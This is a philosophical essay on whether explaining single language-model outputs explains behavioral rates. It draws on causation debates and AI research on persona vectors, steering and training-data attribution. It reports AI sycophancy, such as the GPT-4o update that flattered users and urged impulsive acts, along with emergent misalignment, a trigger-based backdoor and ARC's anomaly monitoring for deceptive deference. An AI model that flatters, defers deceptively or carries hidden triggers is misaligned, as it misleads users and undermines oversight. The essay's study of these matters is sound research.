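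In a 2001 commentary on Rose, the epidemiologists Sharon Schwartz and Ana Diez-Roux defended a view closer to the strong reading. They connected Rose's argument to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who treated a society's suicide rate as a fact about the society, with social causes of its own.

Income inequality is a much-debated candidate for such a cause. Some social epidemiologists hold that it harms the health of almost everyone in an unequal society, whatever their own income. In 1998, the economist Hugh Gravelle objected that the apparent effect could be a statistical artifact. Suppose life expectancy is 60 years for people who earn $10,000, 72 for those who earn $30,000 and 76 for those who earn $50,000. If everyone earns $30,000, average life expectancy is 72. If half earn $10,000 and half earn $50,000, average income is still $30,000 but average life expectancy is 68, even though nobody's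 health depends on anyone else's income.

Bruce Glymour, in *On The Metaphysics of Probabilistic Causation*, found a more basic difficulty. On the usual philosophical account, a cause determines how probable its effect is. But a complete list of what everyone in a society earns already fixes how unequal the society is, so adding that it is unequal can't change anyone's probability of dying. Inequality itself therefore seems to have no effect of its own. The same argument applies to any average or frequency. Glymour rejected the usual account of causation rather than conclude that such causes are impossible, because epidemiologists on both sides treat the question as one for evidence to settle. Someone who prefers to keep that account could instead use the argument against the strong reading.

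Even so, the complete list includes other people's incomes. If a man dies sooner because his neighbors are rich, you can't find out why by studying only his own income and habits. This suggests that asking whether what happens in one case depends on the other cases is more practical than asking whether inequality is "really" a cause.

Biologists study populations in which an individual's chance of survival depends on how common its traits are. In an example from the philosopher Stuart Glennan, fish hunt light and dark water bugs and learn to look for whichever color is more common, so a dark bug's chance of survival depends on how many other bugs are dark. Glennan accepts that this frequency is relevant, but argues that only individual fish and bugs produce any change. Millstein, in *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, replies that the population acts as a whole, since the fish form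 their image of the common color from the population and not from one bug. She compares selection to sifting, which happens to a quantity of flour and not to a single particle. Both agree that the frequency makes a difference to the bugs, and that is enough for a dispute about rates, which doesn't require deciding whether the population itself produces change.

A model's answers in one conversation don't affect its answers in another unless the software carries notes between them. Without such notes, the rate of a behavior can change only if its probability changes on at least one prompt, so the strong reading adds little here.

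### Selection among answers

Answers can affect each other when developers or their software select among them. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated selection in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a room that admits only children who read at a third-grade level. The rule explains why all the children in the room read at that level, but not why any particular child does, which is explained by that child's schooling and upbringing. Sober thought the same about evolution. As Helgeson (2013) puts it in *What selection can and cannot explain*, natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than that same organism having different ones.

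A developer could build such a room around a language model. Suppose the model flatters the user in 10% of its answers. For each request, the software samples eight answers and displays the one that a scoring program rates highest. If the program always rates flattering answers above others, users will see flattery 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). The scoring program explains the rise from 10% to 57%, but it didn't affect how the model wrote any of the flattering answers.

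Whether the scorer helps explain single cases or only the rate depends on whether we count a piece of text or a user's request as a case. The scorer doesn't explain why a particular text is flattering, but it can explain why a user saw flattery when the model had also written a plain answer. Rates of sycophancy usually count responses to prompts, so the scorer helps explain single cases too.

Similarly, in the debate about evolution, Birch (2012) points out in *The negative view of natural selection* that if Sober's argument were sound, what selection can explain would depend on origin essentialism, roughly the doctrine that an organism could not have had a different origin. Birch finds this surprising and argues that it results from a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation.

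Karen Neander's objection to Sober is more important for language models. She argued that selection is cumulative, because making some combinations of genes common changes which new combinations are likely to arise later. Selection therefore helps explain how later individuals came to have their traits. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely, resembles Neander's picture more than Sober's room, because each round changes the model that writes the next round's responses. If raters favored flattery in early rounds, that is part of why the finished model flatters a particular user.

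### The GPT-4o update

The modest reading applies much more readily to language models, because all of a model's answers come from the same training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change in training that affected a model's behavior in general. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

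The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

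A researcher with access only to the updated model could have compared thousands of its flattering replies with its plain ones. They might have found that emotional messages, or stored memories of the user, tended to bring out flattery. OpenAI did see memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Rose would have called such factors markers of susceptibility. The new reward had helped shape both kinds of reply, so its presence could not distinguish them.

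OpenAI's explanation also involves a combination of causes, which can make effects hard to find even when developers compare models. Suppose that two changes each raise the rate of sycophancy from 4% to 5% alone, but together raise it to 12%. After testing each change separately, developers would predict a rate of about 6%. This is the reverse of the problem with duplicate training examples. The combined effect isn't evidence for the strong reading, however, because the two changes could combine in the same way on a single prompt.

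Comparing models was also not enough by itself, because OpenAI's comparison, though suitable, measured the wrong outcome. Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version in a controlled comparison, and they seemed to like it. The company's other tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

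Restoring the old version removed all the update's changes at once, so it couldn't show how much each one had contributed. OpenAI's account doesn't give a rate of sycophancy for either version, or for models with only one of the changes. OpenAI had the best access to the evidence and its explanation is plausible, but it had not yet tested that explanation by adding and removing the changes one at a time.

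### Explaining the average first

Another approach tries to explain a single model's average behavior from the network itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposed this in Paul Christiano's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On a trusted set of examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Researchers first explain that regularity in terms of the model's computations. When the model later predicts in a new situation that the diamond will appear, they ask whether it does so for the normal reason. If a thief has tampered with the cameras, the prediction may look the same, but the original explanation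 won't account for it.

More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. On a new input x*, the output differs from the average by

f(x*) − E[f]

and the goal is to determine how much of this difference comes from the same mechanisms that explain the variation among the trusted examples. The explanation of the average comes first, and the explanation of the single output depends on it. The view that outputs add up to a tendency works in the opposite direction.

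In the simplest version of the proposal, a behavior has several separate reasons, each responsible for a known share of it. Suppose that a model agrees with users for three reasons:

- It works out that the user is right (90% of agreements).
- It doesn't know the answer and takes the user's word for it (9.5%).
- It knows that the user is wrong but defers anyway (0.5%).

Researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe bad ones account for at most 1% of agreements in the trusted data. So they consider every set of reasons that explains at least 99% of those agreements. Only two sets do, one with all three reasons and one with all but deference. If a new agreement results from deference, the set without deference can't explain it, so the method flags it. If the model agreed because it didn't know the answer, both sets explain the agreement, so the method doesn't flag it.

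The method can also flag harmless outputs. If the model's normal behavior had a thousand equally important reasons, each would account for only 0.1% of it. Researchers could leave out any one of them and still explain 99% of the behavior, so every new case would look suspicious. Christiano also notes that a clever new way of protecting the diamond might count as abnormal because the trusted examples contained no thieves.

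All of this requires a definition of "explanation", which ARC doesn't yet have. As a partial substitute, ARC tests whether a method can match or beat random sampling. Sampling can measure a model's rate, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) observes that it shows only that the rate has some reason, not what that reason is. ARC wants a method that calculates the average from the network's structure, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing.

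ARC sets a strict test for such a method. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on sampling would estimate the average at 1. ARC's method would have to estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in its analysis of the network's structure connects those 100 inputs with the rest. It could estimate 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

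Knowing the structure behind a rare behavior can make its rate much easier to estimate. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the structure could measure each condition separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. However, ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations of real models. An explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network itself, but it could still pass the test of prediction if an algorithm used it to calculate rates.

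ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of simple, untrained networks with random weights, without running them on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it relies on random weights. Tendencies such as sycophancy come from training, which creates structure that the method could not find on its own.

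Explaining single outputs is much further off. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that this part of the work is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is concentrating on why models perform well on average. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less likely than not that finding them is practical. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

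Even if ARC succeeds, its explanations would not replace comparisons like Rose's. Christiano's original proposal takes the trained network as given and sets aside how it came to be that way. Such an explanation of the updated GPT-4o would describe how the network turned users' messages into flattery. Explaining why it flattered more than the previous version would also require examining that version, and learning why the two differed would require looking at the training.

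### The same prompt in two models

Defenders of the additive view have a good reply to Rose. A tester can send exactly the same prompt to a model from before a change in training and to one from after it, whereas nobody can live the same life once in Kenya and once in London. Migrants are perhaps the closest thing, and Rose notes that they tend to acquire the disease rates of their new country. Because the change in training is present for all of the new model's answers and none of the old model's, its effect can show up on a single prompt. The average of these effects over all the prompts is exactly the change in the rate, as it is when a training example is removed.

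This reply is a better defense of some kinds of per-example attribution than of others. An influence function in effect already compares two models whose training differed slightly. Prompt-word attribution usually compares different prompts in one model, so it can find what makes a prompt susceptible but not a cause in training that affects all prompts alike.

The comparison also shows whether sycophancy rose a little on every prompt, like the London blood pressures, or a lot on a few. A developer would probably look for different causes in each case.

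A single pair of answers reveals very little, though. Suppose the probability of a sycophantic answer rises from 4% in the old model to 12% in the new one on every prompt, and the tester samples one answer from each model. On 85% of prompts, the two answers will get the same label. On another 3.5%, the old model will be sycophantic and the new one won't. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on one prompt at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need roughly 180 answers from each model. So the reply shows that a single prompt can reveal the shared cause, but generally only if the tester samples many answers to it.

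The tester also needs a pair of models that differ in only one respect. The large gap Parikh found between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't identify a cause, because their developers built them differently in almost every way. Rose's correlation for soft water has the same weakness, since Scottish towns differ from English ones in more than their water. A developer can train a suitable pair, but separating the effects of three changes and all their combinations would take eight versions, which is expensive for a large model.

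Sometimes no suitable model exists for comparison. If every available assistant had learned from ratings by people who like agreement, comparing those assistants would not show the effect of the ratings. A developer would have to train an assistant without such ratings to find out how much they matter.

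## The view that one internal state explains both the output and the rate

Another way to explain a tendency is to find something inside the model that stays the same from one answer to the next. When a glass shatters on a stone floor, the arrangement of its molecules helps explain why. The same arrangement explains why similar glasses usually shatter when dropped. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a readiness to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and call the molecular structure its basis. The basis explains both the single breakage and the high rate of breakages.

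Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, apply this idea to the characters that language models adopt, which they describe as stable "dispositional profiles" with a basis in the network. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In one example, a model learns to answer a coding question with a command that deletes the user's files. When later asked whom it would invite to dinner, it names Hitler. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on file deletion can't plausibly have taught the model what to say about dinner guests. They infer that the network must already have been able to produce such answers, and that training must have changed an internal state that makes many of them likely at once. They propose that this state is the model's position along a direction in its activations.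 Some simple forms of fine-tuning can change that position directly, by adding the same list of numbers to the activations on every prompt.

### One state and many rates

In a simplified version of this view, a language model goes along with the user's error on question i whenever s is greater than tᵢ, where s is the model's general readiness to defer and tᵢ is how strongly question i resists. Differences in tᵢ explain why the model errs on 120 questions and not on the other 880. Given those thresholds, s explains why the rate is 12%. Another model with the same thresholds and a lower s might err on only 5%. If the software samples answers at random, the state explains how probable each answer was, but not which one the software drew.

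This picture has a testable consequence. Suppose that the thresholds in each subject, such as medicine or home repairs, follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rate in that subject is then Φ((s − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Eliminating s from the equations for two subjects gives

Φ⁻¹(rate₂) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate₁), with β = σ₁/σ₂

So if training changes only s, the rates in two subjects should move along a straight line on this scale, no matter how training changes s.

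Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found lines of this kind. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, and measured the same behavior in other subjects. In each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.9. When they used a line fitted to four models to predict the fifth model's rates in the new subject, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. However, they took the idea from earlier work on classifier accuracy, so such a line doesn't require anything like a character trait.

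One result from Mukherjee and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the view. In the toy model, the slope depends only on the questions. But when they restricted training to three consecutive layers, the slope for unsafe advice depended on which three they chose. The slope from medical to home-repair advice was 0.63 for the earliest layers and 0.37 for the last, so training the last layers could teach unsafe medical advice with less spread to other subjects. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the rate in the new subject roughly equaled the rate in the training subject. In these experiments, a single state therefore describes sycophancy better than it describes unsafe advice.

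### Building a direction from contrasting outputs

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept direction is a direction in this space that tracks a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a standard way to find one in their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure:

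1. A capable language model receives the name and description of a trait, and writes pairs of standing instructions, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it.
2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Researchers record its activations at a chosen layer and average them over the tokens of each response.
4. They average over each group of responses and subtract:

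v = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it)

*Persona Matters* (2026), which follows this recipe, used 20 questions and five versions of each instruction. It kept a response only if a judge model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence.

Subtraction removes what the two groups have in common, such as the topics of the questions, but not other differences that accompany the trait. If the sycophantic answers are also more cheerful, v will partly be a direction for cheerfulness. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by contrasting answers that differ in a single letter. In each of its 450 prompts, a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between A and B. Only one letter matches the user's opinion, and it is A in exactly half of the prompts.

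### Monitoring, steering and prediction

Researchers can use a persona vector to monitor a model by computing the projection of its activations onto v, which measures how far they lie along that direction. The projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the coming response will show the trait, before the model has written any of it. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to the activations at every token:

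a ← a + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

The accuracy of such predictions depends on the trait and on how researchers test them. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared projections with instructions written to call for five levels of each trait. The relationship was linear overall but notably weak for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. *PERSONA* (2026) tested ten vectors with a personality questionnaire. For nine of them, the scores rose almost in proportion to the steering strength, with an R² above 0.94 according to the textbook. But a questionnaire measures a model's self-description, which can differ from its behavior. Both tests also varied the trait over a wide range. Predicting which of 1,000 ordinary questions will bring out sycophancy is harder, because the projections probably differ much less.

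Steering can also lower rates directly. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) started with models that showed various traits between 4% and 34% of the time. Steering brought every trait below 6%. Coherence was above 89% except for hallucination in a Llama model, where it fell to 40%.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from the other roles it can play. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress gradually drew the model away from that character, until it agreed that the two of them needed nobody else. The researchers set a minimum for the activations' projection onto this direction and raised the projection to that minimum whenever it fell below. With the minimum in place, the model warned the user against isolation. The method also made such harmful drift substantially less common. This is the kind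 of evidence that would support the view, because one quantity accounts for both a particular reply and how often such replies occur.

### From influence functions to Concept Influence

A persona vector describes a trained model, but it doesn't identify which training examples moved the model along that direction. Kowal and colleagues combine the vector with influence functions to find out. Their method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula for a training example z, −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), but sets f to the activation of a concept instead of the log probability of a completion. The concept's activation is the projection of the activations on a test text x onto the direction v:

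f_v(x) = v · a(x)

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The score estimates how giving z more weight would change the model's internal state, regardless of the words the model then produces. Computing it still requires a test text. Kowal and colleagues sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, used a judge to rank them by how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients over the few highest-ranked answers.

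Computing a gradient for every training example is slow, so they derive cheaper scores by simplifying the formula. The chain rule splits each gradient into two factors:

∇f_v(x) = J(x)ᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀ g(z)

J(x) is a table showing how much each activation on x would change with each parameter, and g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. Replacing H with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives

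I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z)

The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how training on z carries over to the activations on x. Replacing this with the identity matrix as well leaves

I_v(z) ≈ −v · g(z)

The test text has now dropped out, and the score depends only on the direction and the training example. (The minus signs come from the influence formula. Kowal and colleagues leave them out of their version of these steps.)

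Training moves activations against the gradient of the loss. So −g(z) points roughly from the activations on the answer that the model would have written, y′, toward the activations on the answer in the training data, y. Substituting that difference gives the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used to screen training data:

v · [a(y) − a(y′)]

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score, the vector filter:

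v · a(y)

Suppose a gushing training answer scores 8 on the vector filter, and the model's own answer to the same prompt would have scored 7.5. A milder training answer to another prompt scores 5, and the model's own answer would have scored 1. The vector filter ranks the gushing answer higher, although the model would learn little from it. The projection difference is 0.5 for the gushing answer and 4 for the milder one, so ranking by projection difference puts the milder answer first.

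### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school math problems. Half the examples in each dataset were normal. They fine-tuned each model, and a judge rated it from 0 to 100 on two traits, evil and sycophancy. They then retrained without the highest-scoring examples, which should weaken the trait, and separately without the lowest-scoring ones, which should strengthen it.

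For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while its most influential part alone produced about 10. The results for sycophancy were less uniform. In Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. In Llama, all the vector-based methods did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits, and the simple vector filter worked well.

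The scores that take little compute worked when the training data resembled the behavior being judged. They did much worse on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the examples that made Qwen evil. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the faulty solution gives a total of 144 instead of 72. Nothing about that answer looks evil, so its activations need not lie along the evil direction. Its effect on the model's answers about revenge depends on how training on arithmetic carries over to other prompts, and these scores probably failed because they discard the term that represents this.

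The vector filter and the projection difference have the advantage of speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with influence functions. The filter was therefore about 20 times as fast as the last two methods, even without counting the time they take to prepare the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training it on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8. This would be useful to a developer, but it is weak evidence about what explains a tendency,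 because even 2.3 out of 100 is very low.

Kowal and colleagues object to starting from a single example, but they found little difference between querying with only the most trait-typical answer and querying with the top five. This isn't surprising for Concept Influence, because v already summarizes many outputs. The single answer was also unusual, since the judge had picked it as the most extreme of many. Still, the result suggests that their improvement came mostly from changing what they measured rather than from using more examples.

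*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a case in which individual instances worked better than their average. The model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers built a vector for each of 150 such prompts and used the vectors to judge which of the 20 language models that wrote the training answers had contributed most to this behavior. They reduced harmful answers most by comparing each training example with every vector separately and keeping the highest similarity. Comparing it with the average vector worked less well. A defender of the additive view could reasonably say that averaging lost information about different versions of the behavior.

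### Why the scores disagree

Influence functions and vector methods don't appear to measure the same thing, because they rank training examples quite differently. The vector filter, the projection difference and Concept Influence generally agreed with one another more than the first two agreed with influence functions. Concept Influence and influence functions use the same gradients and Hessian and differ only in their target, which is the concept's activation for Concept Influence and the text of an answer for influence functions. Even so, their correlations were only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, so each explained at most about a fifth of the variance in the other.

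An example from Kowal and colleagues shows the effect of that difference. A fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon, and also mentions identity verification and privacy law. The researchers grouped the training data by topic, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognizable features, to see which topics had the most influence. The top topics were legal terms, tax relief and restaurants according to influence functions, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime according to Concept Influence. An influence function for this answer covers all of its words, including those unrelated to evil.

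The scores that take little compute also differ from influence functions because they measure resemblance rather than how training on one example affects outputs on other prompts.

A low correlation alone doesn't prove that two methods measure different quantities, since two noisy measurements of the same quantity also correlate weakly. Influence functions for large models are noisy, but noise would not explain why the scores that take less compute do well on data that resembles the trait and badly on arithmetic. If the methods measure different things, the question "which examples caused this tendency?" has no single answer until a researcher specifies whether the tendency is the rate of certain answers or a position along a direction. The two definitions give the same answer only to the extent that the position determines the rate.

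### Does the direction presuppose the tendency?

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates that it puts people to sleep. One could make a similar complaint about persona vectors. Researchers collect answers that a judge has labeled sycophantic, average their activations, and then explain sycophancy by saying that the model's activations resemble those of sycophantic answers.

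Researchers extract the vector from answers written under special instructions, but it also changes what the model does without those instructions. So it doesn't just describe the answers used to build it, as the complaint supposes. The vector can also exist in a model that doesn't show the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method sometimes can't find a direction, and that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can be used instead. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted from early versions of OLMo 3, before it had become an assistant, still steered the finished assistant. In both cases, though, the researchers needed some model that could produce the trait.

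Kowal and colleagues avoided even that requirement in a small experiment. They trained a model to write hostile text whenever a trigger phrase appeared, then looked for internal features that were new after this training, without using the trigger or the hostile text to guide the search. The best set of features ranked training examples containing the trigger above normal ones with an average precision of about 0.95, where chance would give 0.5. This shows that an internal explanation doesn't have to start from examples of the behavior. However, the model had only 33 million parameters, and the behavior was much simpler than sycophancy.

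If the direction is present in models with and without the tendency, only their different positions along it can explain why one has a higher rate, and explaining those positions requires looking at training. The direction and the position may also depend on the training data in different ways. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small set of examples was critical to learning a concept. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) removed the training examples with the most influence on certain components of small language models, up to 10% of the data. In most cases this only delayed the components' formation. Yet in Kowal and colleagues' experiments, a small part of the fine-tuning data had a large effect on how evil the model became. These results plausibly mean that a wide range of data creates a direction, and a much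 smaller set can move a model along it.

### Does the direction cause the behavior?

A direction could also track a trait without causing it. Yang and colleagues used their sycophancy direction to score the datasets from each stage of training. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a pleasant tone. They call high scores suggestive but not proof of a cause.

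Steering is the natural test because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. Sometimes a direction that detects a behavior fails this test. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers could detect sycophancy in several parts of a network, including the main stream of activations that runs between layers. Steering along the direction they found in that stream didn't work, and they succeeded only in a few components in the middle layers.

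Successful steering shows that adding the vector is enough to change the behavior. Goodfire's result fits the comparison with fragility especially well because the vector created a readiness to comply that appeared only under the right conditions. Adding the averaged vector to an earlier version of OLMo 2 made it comply with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but had almost no effect on requests without one.

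The vector may still affect more than sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering direction for sycophancy overlapped almost equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts. Steering against it may therefore reduce deference by making the model agree less with everyone, including users who are right. Other researchers have found separate directions for different kinds of agreement and praise.

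Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. To a first approximation, steering changes the model's output scores by αJv, where J is now a table showing how each activation affects each output score. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v + v₀ changes the scores exactly as v does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this to show that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect. It also compares vectors found by two methods and reports similar trait scores from both, even when the vectors were more than 120 degrees apart. This test compared the two vectors with each other, so the similar scores could mean that neither had much effect.

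The proof only slightly weakens the idea of a common basis, because all the equivalent vectors produce the same Jv and so share whatever affects the output. It is a bigger problem for monitoring and for screening data, because v and v + v₀ can give different projections for the same text. A vector that steers well may therefore still rank training examples badly.

The effects of steering and training also vary differently across a network's layers. Mukherjee and colleagues produced the most unsafe answers by steering in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B. But when they fine-tuned a few layers at a time, the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects generally declined from the earliest layers to the last, with no peak in the middle. We therefore can't reliably infer how training makes a behavior general from where steering most easily produces it.

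For explaining a rate that a model already has, subtracting the vector is more informative than adding it. If the model's position along the direction is what makes it sycophantic, moving it back should make it less so. Yang and colleagues steered three models both ways on 20 prompts and had a judge score their sycophancy from 0 to 100:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
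| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Adding the vector roughly doubled the sycophancy scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but barely affected OLMo 3's, perhaps because of the layer the team chose. Subtracting it lowered all three scores, but only OLMo 3's 11-point drop was clearly larger than the uncertainty from using so few prompts. It is therefore unclear how much of the ordinary sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 the vector explains.

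## The view that the two are separate questions linked by extra assumptions

If subtracting a persona vector halves a model's rate of sycophancy, the model's position along that direction helps explain the rate. But it may not explain a particular sycophantic answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. Some philosophers distinguish individual causal claims, such as "the user's remark caused this wrong answer", from general ones, such as "users' remarks cause wrong answers", and hold that neither kind implies the other. On this view, explaining single outputs can still provide evidence about a tendency, and vice versa, but only with extra assumptions.

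### Harry, the squirrel and the plant

In Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* (1986), the two philosophers disagree about how these claims are related. Sober's main example is Harry, a smoker who has a heart attack. On the theory Sober defends, the general claim that smoking causes heart attacks in a population means that

P(heart attack | smoking, B) > P(heart attack | no smoking, B)

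for every background B. A background is a complete combination of the other relevant factors, such as exercise and diet.

The general claim that smoking causes heart attacks can be true even if Harry's smoking didn't cause his. Smoking raised his risk, but something else may have produced the attack. The claim can also be false even if his smoking did cause the attack, because smoking might raise the risk for people like Harry and lower it for others. A general claim can even be true when it has no cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ellery Eells's example that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. *Token-level probabilistic causation* (Eells, 1991) treats individual causation as a relation between two events that actually happened, and general causation as a relation between properties.

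Sober also doubts that probabilities alone can settle individual claims. Suppose a golf ball is rolling toward the cup when a squirrel kicks it. The kick makes the ball less likely to go in, but it ricochets several times and drops into the cup anyway. Sober says the kick caused the ball to go in. Now suppose someone sprays a healthy plant with a chemical that usually kills plants, and the plant survives. Nobody would say the spray caused it to survive. In both cases an event made an outcome less likely and the outcome still happened, so something other than the probabilities must distinguish them.

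Papineau replies that the ball went in despite the kick, just as the plant survived despite the spray. He suspects that people who disagree are imagining extra details that would have made the kick helpful. On his account, Harry's smoking caused his heart attack if it raised his chance of having one in his actual circumstances, and no further fact is needed.

The same disagreement could arise over a language model. Suppose that adding "please be honest" to a prompt lowers the chance of flattery from 10% to 5%. In one answer, the model writes, "To be honest, this is the best essay I have ever read." A method that traces the answer through the network might correctly find that the request led to the words "to be honest", which led to the flattery. Sober could say that the request caused this flattery, and Papineau would say that the model flattered the user despite it. Both could still agree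 that such requests make flattery rarer, so a trace of one flattering answer can suggest the opposite of the request's effect on the rate.

### One kind of causation or two

Some philosophers deny that there are two kinds of causation. Hausman (1998), in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, argues that general causal claims are only generalizations about individual ones. On this view, "Smoking causes heart attacks" summarizes many facts about particular smokers. Others, such as David Hume, explain individual causal claims by general ones. For Hume, one event caused another because events of the first type are always followed by events of the second.

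The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for Hume's side. Someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes doesn't generally cause stains. The plutonium example is a difficulty for Hausman's side, because there are no individual deaths to generalize about. Papineau avoids it by reading general claims as claims about what can happen. In his sense, smoking is a cause of heart attacks in a population if it can cause one in some person, given the right background.

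This dispute matters less for explaining rates than one might expect. Even if Hausman is right that general claims are about individual cases, a tester who knew only that stated opinions cause wrong answers wouldn't know which wrong answers they caused, or how many, and would need more information to explain a particular answer.

### Must a cause raise the chance everywhere?

Sober's definition requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background. Philosophers call this requirement contextual unanimity, and Eells defended it too. In *Probabilistic Causality*, Dupré (1990) objects that the requirement makes general claims far too easy to refute. Suppose that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average, but protects a small minority of people who have an unusual constitution. The requirement then implies that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer in the population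 as a whole. Dupré writes that accepting it would have vindicated the tobacco industry's apologists, since nobody can rule out such a minority.

Eells answered that causal claims are always relative to a population. Smoking causes cancer among people without the unusual constitution, prevents it among those with it, and is a "mixed" factor for the two groups combined. Dupré replied that investigators would then have to identify every relevant factor before they knew which population their claim was about. With 31 yes-or-no factors, there are more than two billion possible backgrounds, and many of them would contain nobody. A controlled experiment would also reveal very little about causes, because it measures only the average effect. Eells accepted that averages are not enough, and called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

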